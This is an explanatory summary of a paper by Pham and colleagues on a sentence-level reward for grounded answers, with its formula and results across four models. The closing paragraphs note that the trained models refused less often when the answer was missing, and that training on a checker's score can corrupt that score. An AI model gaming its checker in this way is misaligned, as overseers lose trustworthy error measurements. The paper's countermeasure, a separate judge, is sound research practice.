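Pham and colleagues propose a reward for individual sentences, Authored-Sentence Credit. A sentence earns nothing if at least half its words are in copied runs of five or more words, if the question alone supports it, or if the checker puts its probability of support, p, at 0.5 or less. Otherwise, it earns

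1 − ln(p) / ln(0.5),

which gives 0.26 for a p of 0.6 and 0.85 for a p of 0.9. The program then compares each sentence with all the other sentences written for the same question. A copied sentence can therefore become less likely even when it is part of a good answer. Ordinary GRPO barely makes this distinction. Of the sentences whose likelihood it changed, it made 72.0% of the copied ones more likely, compared with 75.5% of the supported sentences that the model had written itself.

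The researchers tested four models on five datasets. In the median case, the error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38% and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals became less common. Human annotators confirmed an improvement for one model, whose unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. A binary reward, which gave every supported sentence the same credit, led to a higher error rate than the graded reward on all five datasets.

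The trained models also refused less often when the passages did not contain the answer, even though refusing would have been better. A model that answers refund questions needs to say when the policy doesn't cover a question, so its developers would have to reward that separately. They may also want to allow copying, since quoting a deadline word for word is safer than paraphrasing it. For such a model, losing content, as the 14-word answers did, is a more serious fault than copying.

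A reward based on a checker's score can also make that score useless for evaluation. Pham and colleagues therefore measured errors with a judge they had not used in training, from a different model family. Developers who train on one checker should do the same, and measure coverage, refusals and answer length alongside the error rate.
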